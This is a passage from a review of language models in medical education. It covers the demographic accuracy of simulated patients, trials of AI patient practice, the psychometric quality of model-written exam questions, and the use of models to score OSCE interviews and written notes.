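| Score of 20 or more | 0 of 14,400 | 0.6% |
| Low-income mean minus high-income mean | 4.75 points | 2.02 points |
| Black mean minus white mean | −0.13 points | +0.33 points |

Keough calls this the coherence-fidelity dissociation. A patient is coherent if the symptoms fit together, and a population is faithful if it has the right mix of patients. Checking cases one at a time tests only coherence, so a teacher could approve every patient in a set that contained hardly anyone healthy and nobody severely depressed.

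The models didn't exaggerate every group difference. They more than doubled the gap between poor and rich patients, but the small gap between Black and white adults disappeared (the simulated gap of −0.13 is statistically indistinguishable from zero). A school can't correct both errors with one instruction to tone down stereotypes.

Some of the excess depression may reflect the comparison with a household survey, since people who see a doctor are more depressed than people in such a survey. When Keough used published figures for primary care patients instead, about half of the excess remained. More recent survey data, from 2021 to 2023, also narrowed the gap but did not close it for any group. An excess of mildly depressed patients is probably harmless for teaching, because a psychiatry course needs patients with symptoms. The lack of severe cases matters more, although a teacher can ask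 for one. The prompts in this study asked for whatever was statistically likely for the person described, so the results apply best when the teacher does not specify the severity.

The same prompt also produced different patients on different runs. Two runs differed in severity category about a third of the time, and fell on opposite sides of the treatment threshold about a fifth of the time. In an OSCE, two students at the same station could therefore meet patients who need different care. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum greatly reduced this variation for GPT-4o-mini but made no clear difference for GLM-4.7.

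### What students gain from practice

The best evidence in favour of these tools is a two-site randomised trial reported in *AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025). Between November 2023 and January 2024, 125 students had two and a half months of access to DocSimulator, which runs on GPT-4, while 122 others had standard training. The students with access then scored a median of 11.4 in a faculty-run OSCE, against 10.7 for the others, and felt better prepared and less stressed.

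*Artificial intelligence based clinical exam training* (Xi, 2026) reports scores out of 20, so the gain was modest, and its confidence interval ran from 0 to 1.2 points. The students worked through up to 16 scenarios by typing, and received automatic scores and written feedback. The two groups did equally well at a control station where they had to examine an ear, which is reassuring because practice at typed interviews should not improve how students handle an instrument. The examiners did not know which students had used the platform, which matters because the trial's last author, Kévin Yauy, developed the platform, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *De l’IA pour être plus proche du patient*.

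The trial shows that adding the platform to standard training helped a little. It can't show whether an AI patient is better than the same hours of practice with a classmate, or how much of the gain came from the feedback. Feedback may matter a good deal. In a study by Borg (2026), students who received AI-generated feedback scored 7.39 out of 10 in an OSCE-style test with a human simulated patient, against 6.68 for the comparison group.

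Merla (2026), in *AI-assisted virtual patient simulation and communication self-efficacy in healthcare professions students*, made a more direct comparison between 28 students at the University of Foggia in Italy who practised communication with a ChatGPT patient by voice and 28 who did role-play with human facilitators. A week later, the ChatGPT group was considerably more confident in its communication skills but no less apprehensive about communicating. Merla measured confidence only after the course, and confidence is weaker evidence than an exam score because students' self-ratings can differ from their performance. In the trial by Yanagita and Uehara, students rated themselves more actively engaged in taking a history with the AI patient but scored lower with it. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education*, found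 that most gains in confidence were short-term and self-reported, with little evidence that they carried over to real patients.

All of this is consistent with the HIV audit. A student could get better at structuring an interview while picking up a false idea of who is at risk from the same 16 patients. An OSCE score would reflect only the improvement, unless the exam included a patient who did not fit the stereotype.

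Simulated patients can also represent people whom a school can't easily hire. DocSimulator, for example, includes patients with rare diseases. In *Steven Allon, MD*, an interview published by the Society of General Internal Medicine in the US, Allon describes an AI patient for training in transgender care. His team worked with transgender and gender-diverse people in a 2025 pilot study and concluded that cisgender actors should play transgender patients only in narrow situations. Transgender actors are hard to find, partly because of institutional barriers, so the team is building the AI patient with community members.

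This is a good reason to want the technology, but stereotypes are also hardest to rule out for these patients. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, found that language models produced more negative stereotypes of these groups in response to survey questions about social perceptions. In Keough's data, the scores of transgender patients varied more from run to run than those of equally depressed cisgender patients. Only 16 of the 28,800 profiles reached the severe range, and all 16 were of transgender people. Nobody can say how far off these scores are, because the US has no nationally representative benchmark for depression scores in transgender adults. The team's work with community members can help catch false portrayals, but it can't replace the missing benchmark.

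### Fixing the script and checking each step

The most obvious remedy is to fix the script before the role-play starts. The closest test of this is the control cases in the HIV audit, where the number of predictable answers fell from five to two. This is encouraging, but it only measures the model's output, and no trial has compared students who practised with fixed and unfixed scripts.

People can write the fixed script from real encounters. For *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, researchers collected records, transcripts and videos of real patients and turned them into standard scripts. They trained student actors on these scripts and gave the same scripts to a DeepSeek model. The details in such scripts come from real patients rather than a model's associations, although a small set of patients can also be unrepresentative.

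To save time, a school could let a model draft part of the script. *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations* found that GPT-4o did not consistently write stations that were ready to use. It suggests that teachers first set the learning objectives and the scoring grid, then have the model write only the scenario, which should keep the scenario and the grid consistent.

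For the PrEP interview, a teacher could also choose sexual behaviour separately from demographics, by randomly pairing a list of sexual histories, some risky and some not, with a list of patients. Heterosexual men would then need PrEP about as often as gay men. This departs from real prevalence, but students would have to ask about each patient's sexual history. This method has not been tested either.

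Letting teachers inspect the script would help them notice assumptions they didn't choose. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes Rehearsim, a tool that lets researchers rehearsing interviews choose which subgroups to include and builds each simulated person from literature about that subgroup. The same approach could work for patients, but a patient built from papers about a group may turn out to be the group's average member.

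Even a careful script leaves gaps for the model to fill. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, propose a system called EasyMED that chooses which facts from the case to reveal in a separate step from wording the reply. They designed it to make patients behave more stably, not to remove stereotypes, but it should leave less room for invention when the case contains the answer to a student's question. When the case doesn't, the model still has to supply an answer, so the script should cover sensitive topics that students are likely to ask about, such as alcohol, drugs and sex.

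A school can check for any remaining bias by testing the two steps separately. To test the script step, it can run the same request once for each sex, as with written cases. To test the role-play, it can take one finished script, change only the patient's sex and ask both versions the same questions. In the alcohol example, the first test would reveal the two extra drinks and the second would reveal the two missing ones.

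The school also needs to test the whole simulation, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at Drexel University and the University of Michigan, who combined models into 20 teams to judge how urgently emergency patients needed care. The teams received one case in two versions, which differed only in whether the 47-year-old man with chest pain was described as Black. In 57 of 60 runs, the team rated the Black patient as more urgent, and in the other three there was no difference. The researchers argue that a team can do this even if its models pass the usual checks of accuracy and group averages. Although the experiment tested triage rather than teaching, a simulator in which one model writes the script and another plays the patient is built in a similar way.

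These checks can reveal a large bias, like the gap between 100 and 3 percent, in ten conversations per version. For a smaller bias, such as a difference between 50 and 30 percent, a school would need about 90 conversations per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, although a program can ask the questions.

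## Exam questions written by language models

An exam question can have a wrong answer key, so that students who know the right answer lose marks. It can also be free of factual errors but have distractors so implausible that students who never learned the topic still answer correctly. Newer language models seem to have improved more at writing correct answer keys than at writing plausible distractors.

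### Difficulty and discrimination

Examiners judge an item mainly by two numbers calculated from students' answers. One is item difficulty, the share of students who answer correctly. Despite the name, a higher value means an easier item. If 84 of 100 students get an item right, its difficulty is 0.84.

The discrimination index shows whether stronger students do better on a question than weaker ones. Examiners rank the students by total exam score and usually take the top 27 percent and the bottom 27 percent. They subtract the number of correct answers in the bottom group from the number in the top group, then divide by the size of one group. In a class of 100, each group has 27 students. If 24 of the top group and 12 of the bottom group answer correctly, the index is (24 − 12) / 27 = 0.44. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*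 (Damor, Gill and colleagues, 2026) counts 0.40 or more as excellent and below 0.20 as poor. Some researchers instead calculate the correlation between getting the question right and the total score, which measures much the same thing.

An item that almost every student answers correctly cannot have a high discrimination index. If 95 of 100 students answer correctly, the index is at most 5/27, or about 0.19, which it reaches only when all five students who got the item wrong are in the bottom group of 27.

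The quality of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on its distractors, the wrong answer options. Researchers call a distractor non-functioning if fewer than 5 percent of students choose it. If a question has three distractors and all are non-functioning, at most four students in a class of 100 chose each one, so at least 88 answered correctly, assuming nobody left the question blank.

Easy items can be useful, for example when a school wants to confirm that everyone knows how to treat a severe allergic reaction. A difficulty of 0.98 would then be a good result. But an exam made up mostly of such items can't separate students who are just good enough from those who aren't.

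### What a wrong key does to scores

Suppose the answer key for the item with an index of 0.44 had wrongly listed a distractor that three strong students and nine weak ones chose. The index would then be (3 − 9) / 27 = −0.22. The correct answer was chosen by 24 strong students and 12 weak ones, so 36 of the 54 students would lose a mark they had earned. Another 12 would gain a mark for a wrong answer.

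On a 100-item exam, each of these students' scores is off by one percentage point. This matters little to most of the strong students, who are well above the pass mark. It matters more to the 12 weaker students who knew the answer, because one mark may decide whether they pass.

A negative index is a good warning of a wrong key, but it can miss an item with two correct answers. In groups of 27 strong and 27 weak students, 13 strong students might choose one defensible option and 12 the other, while six weak students choose each. If the key names the first option, the index is (13 − 6) / 27 = 0.26, which looks respectable even though 18 students chose a correct answer and lost the mark.

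### Experts' ratings of older models

*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of model-written and human-written exam questions. It combined 15 studies published up to November 2024. Ten used ChatGPT 3.5 and four used ChatGPT 4, models that few teachers would now choose. The review is a network meta-analysis, which can compare two models that no study tested against each other if studies compared each with the same alternative, such as human authors.

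On a 10-point scale, experts rated ChatGPT 4's questions within 0.13 points of human-written ones for relevance, clarity and distractor quality. Questions from Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 1.2 points lower than human-written ones for clarity and 1.5 points lower for distractor quality.

This evidence is thin because the network contained only two studies for each of these qualities, and Riehm and colleagues rated the certainty of every result as very low. Only five of the 15 studies included human-written items for comparison. Eight of the 15 gave the model's items to students, but none compared students' answers to ChatGPT 4's items with their answers to human-written ones. The ratings therefore show that experts liked the items, but not whether the items worked.

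### When students answer the items

Damor and colleagues tested the newest model in any of these studies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In July 2026, they had it write 30 items on endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root canal treatment, and used every item unedited. Two experienced teachers wrote another 30 on the same ten topics, following the same rules on structure. A hundred dental interns at a college in India then answered all 60 in random order.

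The model's questions were easier, with a median difficulty index of 0.84 compared with 0.715 for the teachers' (higher means easier). Thirteen of the model's questions were answered correctly by more than 85 percent of the interns, compared with three of the teachers'. The model's questions also had a discrimination index 0.16 lower on average, and the index was poor for 11 of them, compared with two of the teachers'.

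Weak distractors explain much of this. Five of the model's items had no functioning distractor and another 14 had only one out of three, while every teacher's item had at least one. Two outside specialists had approved all 60 items before the exam, so reading an item is not enough to tell whether its distractors will tempt anyone. Only three of the teachers' items and one of the model's met all the team's criteria for difficulty, discrimination and distractors.

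Doctors in Hong Kong also found a model's items easier. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 items by GPT-4o with 100 by human experts for an entrance exam in emergency medicine. Reviewers checked both sets, and the model and the experts each revised their own. The 24 doctors answered 78 percent of the model's items correctly and 69 percent of the human ones. Discrimination was similar, at 0.22 for the model's items and 0.26 for the human ones.

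The doctors took the model's items as a mock exam three weeks before the real exam, which used human-written items. They had three more weeks to study for the human-written items and a stronger reason to try hard, so the true gap in difficulty may be larger than 9 points.

Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions*, selected questions much more strictly. They had GPT-4o write 90 items for the Swiss national exam in obstetrics and gynaecology. Their own screening removed half, most often because an item was intellectually too simple (27 drafts) or had structural flaws such as implausible distractors (24). A review board that did not know who had written each item approved 23 of the remaining 45. The exam committee then used 12, choosing the best ones that fitted the exam plan.

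The 12 remaining model items were still easier than the others. The 304 candidates answered 84.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 73.5 percent of new items by experts and 69.4 percent of items from the existing bank. Among the more senior candidates, six of the 11 model items with a single best answer had no functioning distractor, compared with two of the 11 new expert items and five of the 56 from the bank. The model items nonetheless distinguished stronger from weaker candidates about as well as the others did.

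The difference in difficulty is highly significant, but the statistical test treats the candidates, not the items, as the sample. The result is therefore convincing evidence that these 12 GPT-4o items were easier, and weaker evidence that other items written by GPT-4o would be.

A University of Cologne study, *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026), found no such gap. It used 24 matched pairs of questions in radiology, nuclear medicine and radiation oncology. A human expert wrote a question on each topic, and GPT-4o then wrote two drafts from that question's learning objective and specification. The team used the first acceptable draft, and prompted the model again for two topics where neither was good enough. They deleted one filler word but otherwise did not edit the model's questions.

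In a mock exam, 82 students and 46 physicians answered 67 percent of the model's items correctly and 65 percent of those written by humans. Item discrimination was 0.29 for the model's items and 0.27 for the human ones. Participants who guessed which items came from the model were right no more often than chance would predict.

With only 24 items in each group, the study could have missed a real difference in difficulty. Its means and spreads imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 10 percentage points harder to 14 points easier for the model's items, a range that includes the 9-point difference found in Hong Kong. Both items in each pair also appeared in the same exam, so one may have given away the answer to the other.

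Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, fine-tuned a GPT model to fit the course more closely. They trained it further on several hundred examples drawn from lecture slides, past exam questions, national learning objectives and the teachers' own publications. The fine-tuned model wrote half of a 30-question exam that 157 German medical students took as part of their course.

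Again there was no significant difference, but mainly because neither set worked well. The mean discrimination index was 0.08 for the model's items and 0.09 for the teachers'. The team had dropped one of the teachers' items from the analysis because its index was −0.22, which they attributed to unclear wording of the key. Including it would lower the teachers' mean to about 0.07.

The table shows all five comparisons. The studies measured discrimination in different ways, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

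| Study | Model | Selection or revision | Correct answers: model items | Correct answers: human items | Discrimination: model and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damor and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 84% (median) | 71.5% (median) | Model 0.16 lower |
| Law and colleagues | GPT-4o | Revised after expert review | 78% | 69% | 0.22 and 0.26 |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12 chosen from 90 drafts | 84.7% | 73.5% (new), 69.4% (bank) | No significant difference |
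| Linde and colleagues | GPT-4o | First acceptable draft | 67% | 65% | 0.29 and 0.27 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT | Reviewed by an education specialist | 79% | 81% | 0.08 and 0.09 |

### Why the results differ

*Can AI Write MCQs?*, a nursing education study, lists several reasons why such comparisons reach different results, including differences in the model, the prompt, the subject and whether experts rate the questions or students answer them.

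Curation is the most obvious explanation for the different results. The endodontics team kept every draft and found a large gap, whereas the Cologne team rejected unsuitable drafts and found no gap. *Can students identify AI?*, a study at Saarland University in Germany, fits this pattern. Its model-written items were reviewed and edited, and did not differ in difficulty from items taken from the national licensing exam.

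The Swiss examiners curated far more strictly than the Cologne team but still ended up with easy items. Anschuetz and colleagues suggest that the review may have contributed to this, because reviewers may have been more likely to reject complicated drafts as ambiguous. Curation removes items with visible faults, but it makes the set harder only if reviewers can recognise items that are too easy and have enough harder drafts to choose from.

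How precisely the topic is specified probably matters as well. In Cologne, a human had already decided exactly what each item should ask. The Swiss team started with prompts as broad as "gynecology and obstetrics", partly because they did not want to reveal the exam plan to an outside company. The model kept returning to common themes and could not produce usable items on some subjects, such as sexual medicine. The tendency to produce likely text, which leads models to write cases about typical patients, may also lead them to write familiar exam questions. This is a guess, because none of these studies varied the topic instructions alone, but a teacher can easily act on it by giving the model a precise objective.

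The human-written items also differ. The Swiss bank items had been used in earlier exams, and the examiners had revised those with poor statistics. The teacher-written items in the anaesthesiology exam are a much lower standard to match, since more than 90 percent of students answered correctly on nine of the 14.

A better test would give one group of students the draft questions and another group the curated versions of the same questions. None of these studies did this, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the reviewers.

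### How often the items are wrong

Experts who check exam questions written by language models have reported very different error rates, partly because they tested different models and partly because they didn't all count the same things as errors.

Older models often wrote inaccurate questions. Riehm and colleagues pooled four studies of ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard and found that 73 percent of the items were accurate (confidence interval 57 to 87 percent). One of the 15 studies in their review, *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Chat Generative Pre-trained Transformer (ChatGPT)*, found that five of 40 dermatology items were inaccurate and only 16 were both accurate and complex enough for the specialists they were meant to test.

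GPT-4 made few outright mistakes, but it more often wrote questions with more than one possible answer. In *Advantages and pitfalls in utilizing artificial intelligence for crafting medical examinations*, specialists reviewed 210 of its items in 2023. One had a completely wrong answer, and another 13 had more than one possible answer because the vignette left out clinical information or the options overlapped. The Hong Kong reviewers saw the same pattern in GPT-4o's first drafts. Six of the model's 100 items and four of the 100 human-written items had factual errors, but 11 of the model's items had several correct answers or none, compared with one of the human-written items.

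Anatomy seems harder for models, perhaps because it depends on exact spatial relations. *Prompting the Question* reports that 240 of 300 ChatGPT questions on anatomy and embryology were accurate. Accuracy ranged from 66 percent for the heart and blood vessels to 90 percent for three other body systems. In *GenAI and Faculty Collaboration Support Feasible Development of Curriculum-Aligned Open-Access Board-Style Questions*, experts rejected 17 of 100 anatomy questions, mainly for factual errors, and accepted 33 without changes.

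The newest and best result comes from the endodontics study, in which two specialists found no factual errors or wrong answer keys in 30 items written by Claude Sonnet 5. With a sample this small, a true error rate of 10 percent would still produce a set with no errors about 4 percent of the time. Even so, the result is a clear improvement on the early studies, and the items came from a single prompt with no corrections.

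### How often human exams are wrong

People who write exam questions also make mistakes in answer keys, so judging models fairly requires a human baseline. In *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education*, Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues (2025) examined six years of exams at the Siriraj medical school in Bangkok. Of 14,238 items, 81 (0.6 percent) needed correction after students had taken the exam. Of these, 38 had more than one correct answer and 33 had the wrong key. The rest had other faults, such as having no correct answer or being incomplete.

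Although the error rate was only 0.6 percent, 59 of the 236 exams had at least one item that needed correction. A student who takes a dozen exams will probably see several of these items.

The 0.6 percent is not directly comparable with the 6 or 11 percent in GPT-4o's drafts, because the Bangkok figure covers finished exams, after teachers had chosen and checked the items. It also includes only the errors that staff noticed afterwards, mostly through odd patterns in students' answers, so some probably remained. After the Swiss exam, the examiners had to drop five of 94 bank items for factual or formal reasons, even though all of them had passed an earlier review.

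The Hong Kong study offers a better comparison because the same reviewers examined drafts by GPT-4o and by human authors. They found GPT-4o slightly worse on facts and much worse at writing items with exactly one correct answer. But they knew which items came from the model, which may have made them stricter with it. Of the human drafts, 24 had grammar or spelling errors and three had inappropriate, sexist or racist language. The model's drafts had neither problem.

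### Expert review and its cost

Nearly every study recommends that experts review the model's items, but few measured how long this takes. Law and colleagues found that reviewing the model's 100 items took 15 person-hours, about nine minutes each, and reviewing the human-written items took 17. Almost all the time saved was in writing, which took two hours with the model instead of 71. Overall, the model's set took 24.5 hours and the human set 96.

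A saving of nearly three quarters depends on how many drafts are approved. The Swiss examiners approved 23 of the model's 90 drafts, about a quarter, compared with 15 of 25 from a workshop of experts. Generating four drafts for each usable item takes almost no effort, but somebody has to read all four. Anschuetz and colleagues did not report the hours spent, so it isn't clear whether their process saved time.

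Reviewers are good at spotting factual errors but agree much less about an item's quality. In the Cologne study, four experts rated how suitable and how well designed the items were for teaching, and their agreement was close to chance. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal, 2026) also found low agreement. Three specialists in medical education rated how well 85 human-written exam items matched their learning outcomes on a five-point scale, and all three gave the same score to only one item. One colleague's approval is therefore weak evidence that an item is good, whether a person or a model wrote it. Linde and colleagues recommend using several reviewers with a shared scoring guide, though they did not test whether this helps.

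For recent models, reviewers would probably do best to focus on the distractors. A teacher who has marked hundreds of scripts knows which mistakes students make, while the model's distractors are guesses at them. Damor and colleagues recommend that teachers rewrite the distractors and leave most of the drafting to the model, but they deliberately allowed no editing, so their study can't show how much rewriting would improve the items. A school could also ask one class the question without any options, collect the wrong answers and have the model turn the most common ones into distractors, though none of the studies here tested this.

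### Pilot testing

The surest way to find out whether a distractor works is to try the item on students before it counts toward a score. Large examining bodies mix unscored items into real exams so that candidates take them seriously. For example, from 2027 the American Osteopathic Board of Family Physicians will add 25 unscored items to each of two certification exams without telling candidates which ones they are.

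Medical schools find this harder because the statistics are unreliable in small groups. With 24 students, as in the Hong Kong study, the top and bottom groups have about six people each. One student's answer changes the discrimination index by about 0.17, enough to move an item from poor to good. Students may also tell next year's class which questions they saw.

A school that can't pilot its items can still check the statistics after the exam and correct the key before it releases the results. The Bangkok school automatically flagged any item that fewer than 25 percent of students answered correctly or that correlated negatively with the total score. These two rules caught 66 of the 77 faulty items for which statistics were available. Staff found the other 11 because they also examined items in which students chose another option at least as often as the keyed one.

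Ten of the 11 questions had more than one correct answer. GPT-4o's drafts had this fault much more often than human ones, so a school that uses model-written questions has a particular reason to compare how many students chose each option and not rely on the two rules alone. This check takes little work because the exam software already has the data.

### Using models to check items

Models can also review items written by people or other models. Aydin and colleagues gave three models from 2024 and 2025 their 85 items and a list of technical flaws published by the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which produces US licensing exams. The experts had found at least one flaw in 50 of the items. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43 of these and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 44, and each also flagged 12 of the 35 items in which the experts had found no flaws. Llama 3.3 flagged only five of the 50.

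The two better models are useful for a first pass, but they did best on flaws that are easy to see. Their ratings matched the experts' almost perfectly on negatively worded questions, such as "Which of these is not a cause of chest pain?", but hardly matched on whether the correct answer stood out too obviously. Gemini and the experts each flagged 14 items for this second flaw, but mostly different ones. A correct answer that stands out helps make an item too easy, so the models were weakest at the kind of check that model-written items most need. The experts did not agree well with each other on this flaw either, so it is hard to say whose ratings were right.

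Other tools work in a similar way. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes SAQUET, which checks items against 19 criteria using both fixed rules and a language model. The review notes that removing a flaw changes the item but doesn't prove that the scores are better. *Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations*, which includes a case study of the Korean medical licensing exam, has the model check its own drafts against a list of requirements, such as giving normal ranges with laboratory results. The review treats this check as a first filter before expert review and pilot testing, never as a replacement for them.

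An examiner can check for wrong answers in an exam's key by having several models take the exam and reviewing every question where their answers differ from the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, did this before using the exams to test models. The researchers rechecked each question on which at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong answers in the key for the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam.

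This check is promising because current models answer medical exam questions well and the procedure costs almost nothing. A split between two options would also suggest that both are correct. The main danger is that the checker makes the same mistake as the author, so it makes sense to use models from different companies. The studies here don't show how many wrong keys the method would catch in medical exams or how many good items it would wrongly flag.

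### What licensing and board examiners do

Examining bodies have been cautious. NBME (2026) says that subject matter experts write its content and that its staff work with them to remove flaws that could confuse candidates or introduce bias. This doesn't rule out some of those experts using a model to draft questions. In 2024, the NBME researcher Victoria Yaneva described the evidence on AI-assisted item writing as anecdotal, according to the American Board of Medical Specialties report *AI's Potential to Transform Assessments*.

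The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology (ABOG) relies on more than 250 volunteer physicians a year to write exam items, and organising them is expensive. According to ABOG's *Artificially Generated Items*, the board has used a private language model to turn material from its oral exams into multiple-choice items. Each oral item includes a vignette, a discussion prompt and an examiner's guide, so the model starts from clinical content the board already owns. Using a private model also keeps unpublished exam material out of public chatbots. At the American Board of Family Medicine, Wang, Price and colleagues evaluated models for writing clones, which are new versions of existing items, in *Lessons Learned in Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Clone Item Development*.

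A clone of an existing exam question may avoid some of the problems the Swiss examiners had, because the original question sets the topic and its statistics show which wrong answers candidates chose. The clone still needs its own trial, since a small change to a vignette can make a second answer correct.

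## Language models that grade students

A wrong answer key usually shows up in the exam statistics because it affects everyone who sits the exam. When a language model grades an interview or a written answer, each error affects only one student and is harder to detect, and some groups of students may suffer more errors than others. Much of the medical research concerns history-taking, in which students question a patient about symptoms and past illnesses. History-taking is almost entirely speech, which software can turn into text.

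### How a model scores an interview

Speech recognition software transcribes a recording of the student, and the model receives the transcript along with a checklist. The model compares each checklist item with what the student said and awards full, partial or no marks, which are then added up to give a total score.

Suppose a checklist for a patient with a cough gives one mark for asking about fever and two for asking how much and for how long the patient has smoked. A student asks, "Have you had a temperature?" and later, "Do you smoke?" The model should award the first mark even though the student never said "fever". The second item is harder to grade because the student raised the subject without asking for details, and two careful examiners might disagree about how many marks to give.

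Other mistakes start in the transcript. If the student asks "Any chills?" and the software writes "Any skills?", the transcript no longer contains the question. The model could infer it from a full reply, such as "No chills, just the cough", but not from a plain "No". Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, report occasional errors of this kind at a Beijing teaching hospital, mainly with medical terms and fast speech, but did not record how often they happened.

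Speech software also tends to make more errors with accents that were rare in its training recordings. If two students asked the same 35 questions, each worth one checklist item, and the software garbled 5 percent of one student's questions and 2 percent of the other's, the first student would lose credit for about one more item.

Even a perfect transcript leaves a lot out. "I'm sorry to hear that" reads the same whether the student is looking at the patient or at the clock. A model that has only the text can't tell that a student listened to the patient's lungs unless somebody mentions it.

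In *AI for Clinical Competency Assessment*, Zhang, Daniels and colleagues review 21 studies of AI patients, including a virtual reality system that scored nursing students' empathy from their words and voice. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.81 with those of educators, where 1 means identical scores and 0 means no agreement. The educators' agreement with each other was only slightly better, at 0.82 to 0.88. Results from video are less reassuring so far. In a study by Tekin and colleagues that the review cites, AI models scored recorded OSCE performances more generously than human examiners did. For an injection into a muscle, the mean score was 28.23 from the models and 25.25 from the examiners.

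### A model as second examiner

Many history-taking exams have one examiner per student, because a second would roughly double the work. *Transcript-based large language model scoring as a low-cost second rater* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could serve as the second examiner. The study used 240 transcripts from a final exam in which students interviewed simulated patients in six cases. An examiner had scored each interview live, and a DeepSeek model then independently scored the same 8,405 checklist items.

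The two scores agreed on 7,523 items (89.5 percent), and the workflow accepted these automatically. Three experts, who knew neither score, marked the other 882 again. At least two experts agreed on 818 of them, and this majority view became the reference standard.

| Measure | Examiner | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed items where the score matched the experts' | 27.9% | 65.5% |
| Average error on a disputed item, in points | 0.75 | 0.37 |
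| Disputed items given zero, of those the experts gave zero | 26.1% | 69.3% |
| Grade bands that changed after the experts' corrections | 29.2% | 19.2% |

The first three rows exaggerate the examiners' overall error rate because they cover only items on which at least one of the two scores had to be wrong. The team also had experts check 752 of the accepted items, and the experts confirmed 99.1 percent of them. If that rate holds for all the accepted items, the examiners were right on about 92 percent of the whole exam and the model on about 96 percent. The examiners were also right on about 228 disputed items that the model got wrong, so a school that replaced them with the model would lose those correct scores.

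The audit implies about 70 shared errors among the accepted items, or one for every three or four interviews. These errors are a small drawback compared with the work of checking 7,523 items by hand.

An average of fewer than four items per interview were disputed, but correcting them moved 29.2 percent of the examiners' grades into a different band. Many of these changes were probably downward, since the examiners had often given marks where the experts gave none. The model alone would also have put nearly one in five grades in the wrong band, which is a strong argument against using it alone.

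Feng and colleagues estimate that the workflow cuts expert review by about 90 percent, since only 882 of the 8,405 items need it. But three experts marked each of these items, making 2,646 judgments, so the reduction is about 69 percent compared with one extra examiner marking everything once. A school could get the full reduction by using a single expert, but the result would depend more on who that expert was, because the experts agreed only moderately on the disputed items (a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

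The team repeated the scoring with a lightweight online model and with one that a hospital can run on its own computers. Both still outperformed the examiners, though by a smaller margin, and each matched the experts about half the time.

### Why a transcript favours the model

The experts who settled the disputes worked from transcripts, as the model did, whereas the examiner had been in the room. Suppose a student touches her own jaw and left arm and asks a patient with chest pain, "Does it spread?" The examiner gives her the mark for asking about pain in the jaw and arm. The transcript contains only the vague question, so the model gives zero, and the experts will probably do the same. The study then counts the examiner as wrong and the model as right, although the examiner had better information. A mistranscribed question has the same effect.

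Some of the examiners' apparent leniency in the table may therefore be accurate marking of things the transcript missed. Some is probably real leniency, because examiners get tired, and a good overall impression can lead them to credit questions a student never asked. The study can't separate the two. Feng and colleagues accept this and say that a model can't replace a second human examiner until someone tests it against a standard that doesn't depend on transcripts. For example, experts could watch a video of each disputed moment.

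The problem hardly affects the accepted items, because the examiner in the room had given them the same score as the model. There is therefore a stronger case for accepting scores when the model and the examiner agree than for claiming that the model marks better than the examiner.

### Checklists, communication, notes and short answers

Models agree most closely with human raters on concrete checklists. In two studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on 45 history categories with a kappa of 0.83, and a Chinese system for history-taking reached intraclass correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with human scores.

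Communication skills are harder for language models to grade. When 12 students practised breaking bad news, ChatGPT gave them an average of 27.9 or 24.1 points out of 30, depending on the prompt, while faculty gave 16.8. In pharmacy counselling, the correlation between model and human scores ranged from slightly negative to 0.72 across the categories, and was weaker where the grader had to infer more. In a third study, models scored students' work on neurology cases about 12 percentage points too high. A school can correct a constant excess like that by subtracting it from every score, but this doesn't fix a ranking of students that differs from the experts' ranking.

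Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when DeepSeek-V3 and ten faculty members scored 92 students who had interviewed an AI patient by voice. The intraclass correlation was 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. Nearly all the students did well, which lowers intraclass correlations, and correcting for this raised the correlation for the total score from 0.51 to about 0.72. The model's total differed from the faculty's by an average of 3.1 points out of 100.

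The paper reports that the model's lowest score was 77, while the lowest faculty score was 84. These figures suggest that the model was relatively harsh on weaker students, although the paper concludes that it was relatively generous to them.

A written note avoids the transcript problem because the text is the student's own work. In *Assessing the Ability of a Large Language Model to Score*, Burke, Hoang and colleagues (2024) had both ChatGPT 3.5 and the actors who played a simulated patient score the notes that first-year students wrote after interviewing the patient. According to *Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education*, there were 168 notes with 85 items each, and the model scored 1 percent of the items incorrectly, or about one per note, compared with 7.2 percent, or about six per note, for the actors. The actors are a lower standard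 than trained examiners, but the model was already old in 2024, so a current one would probably do at least as well on the same notes.

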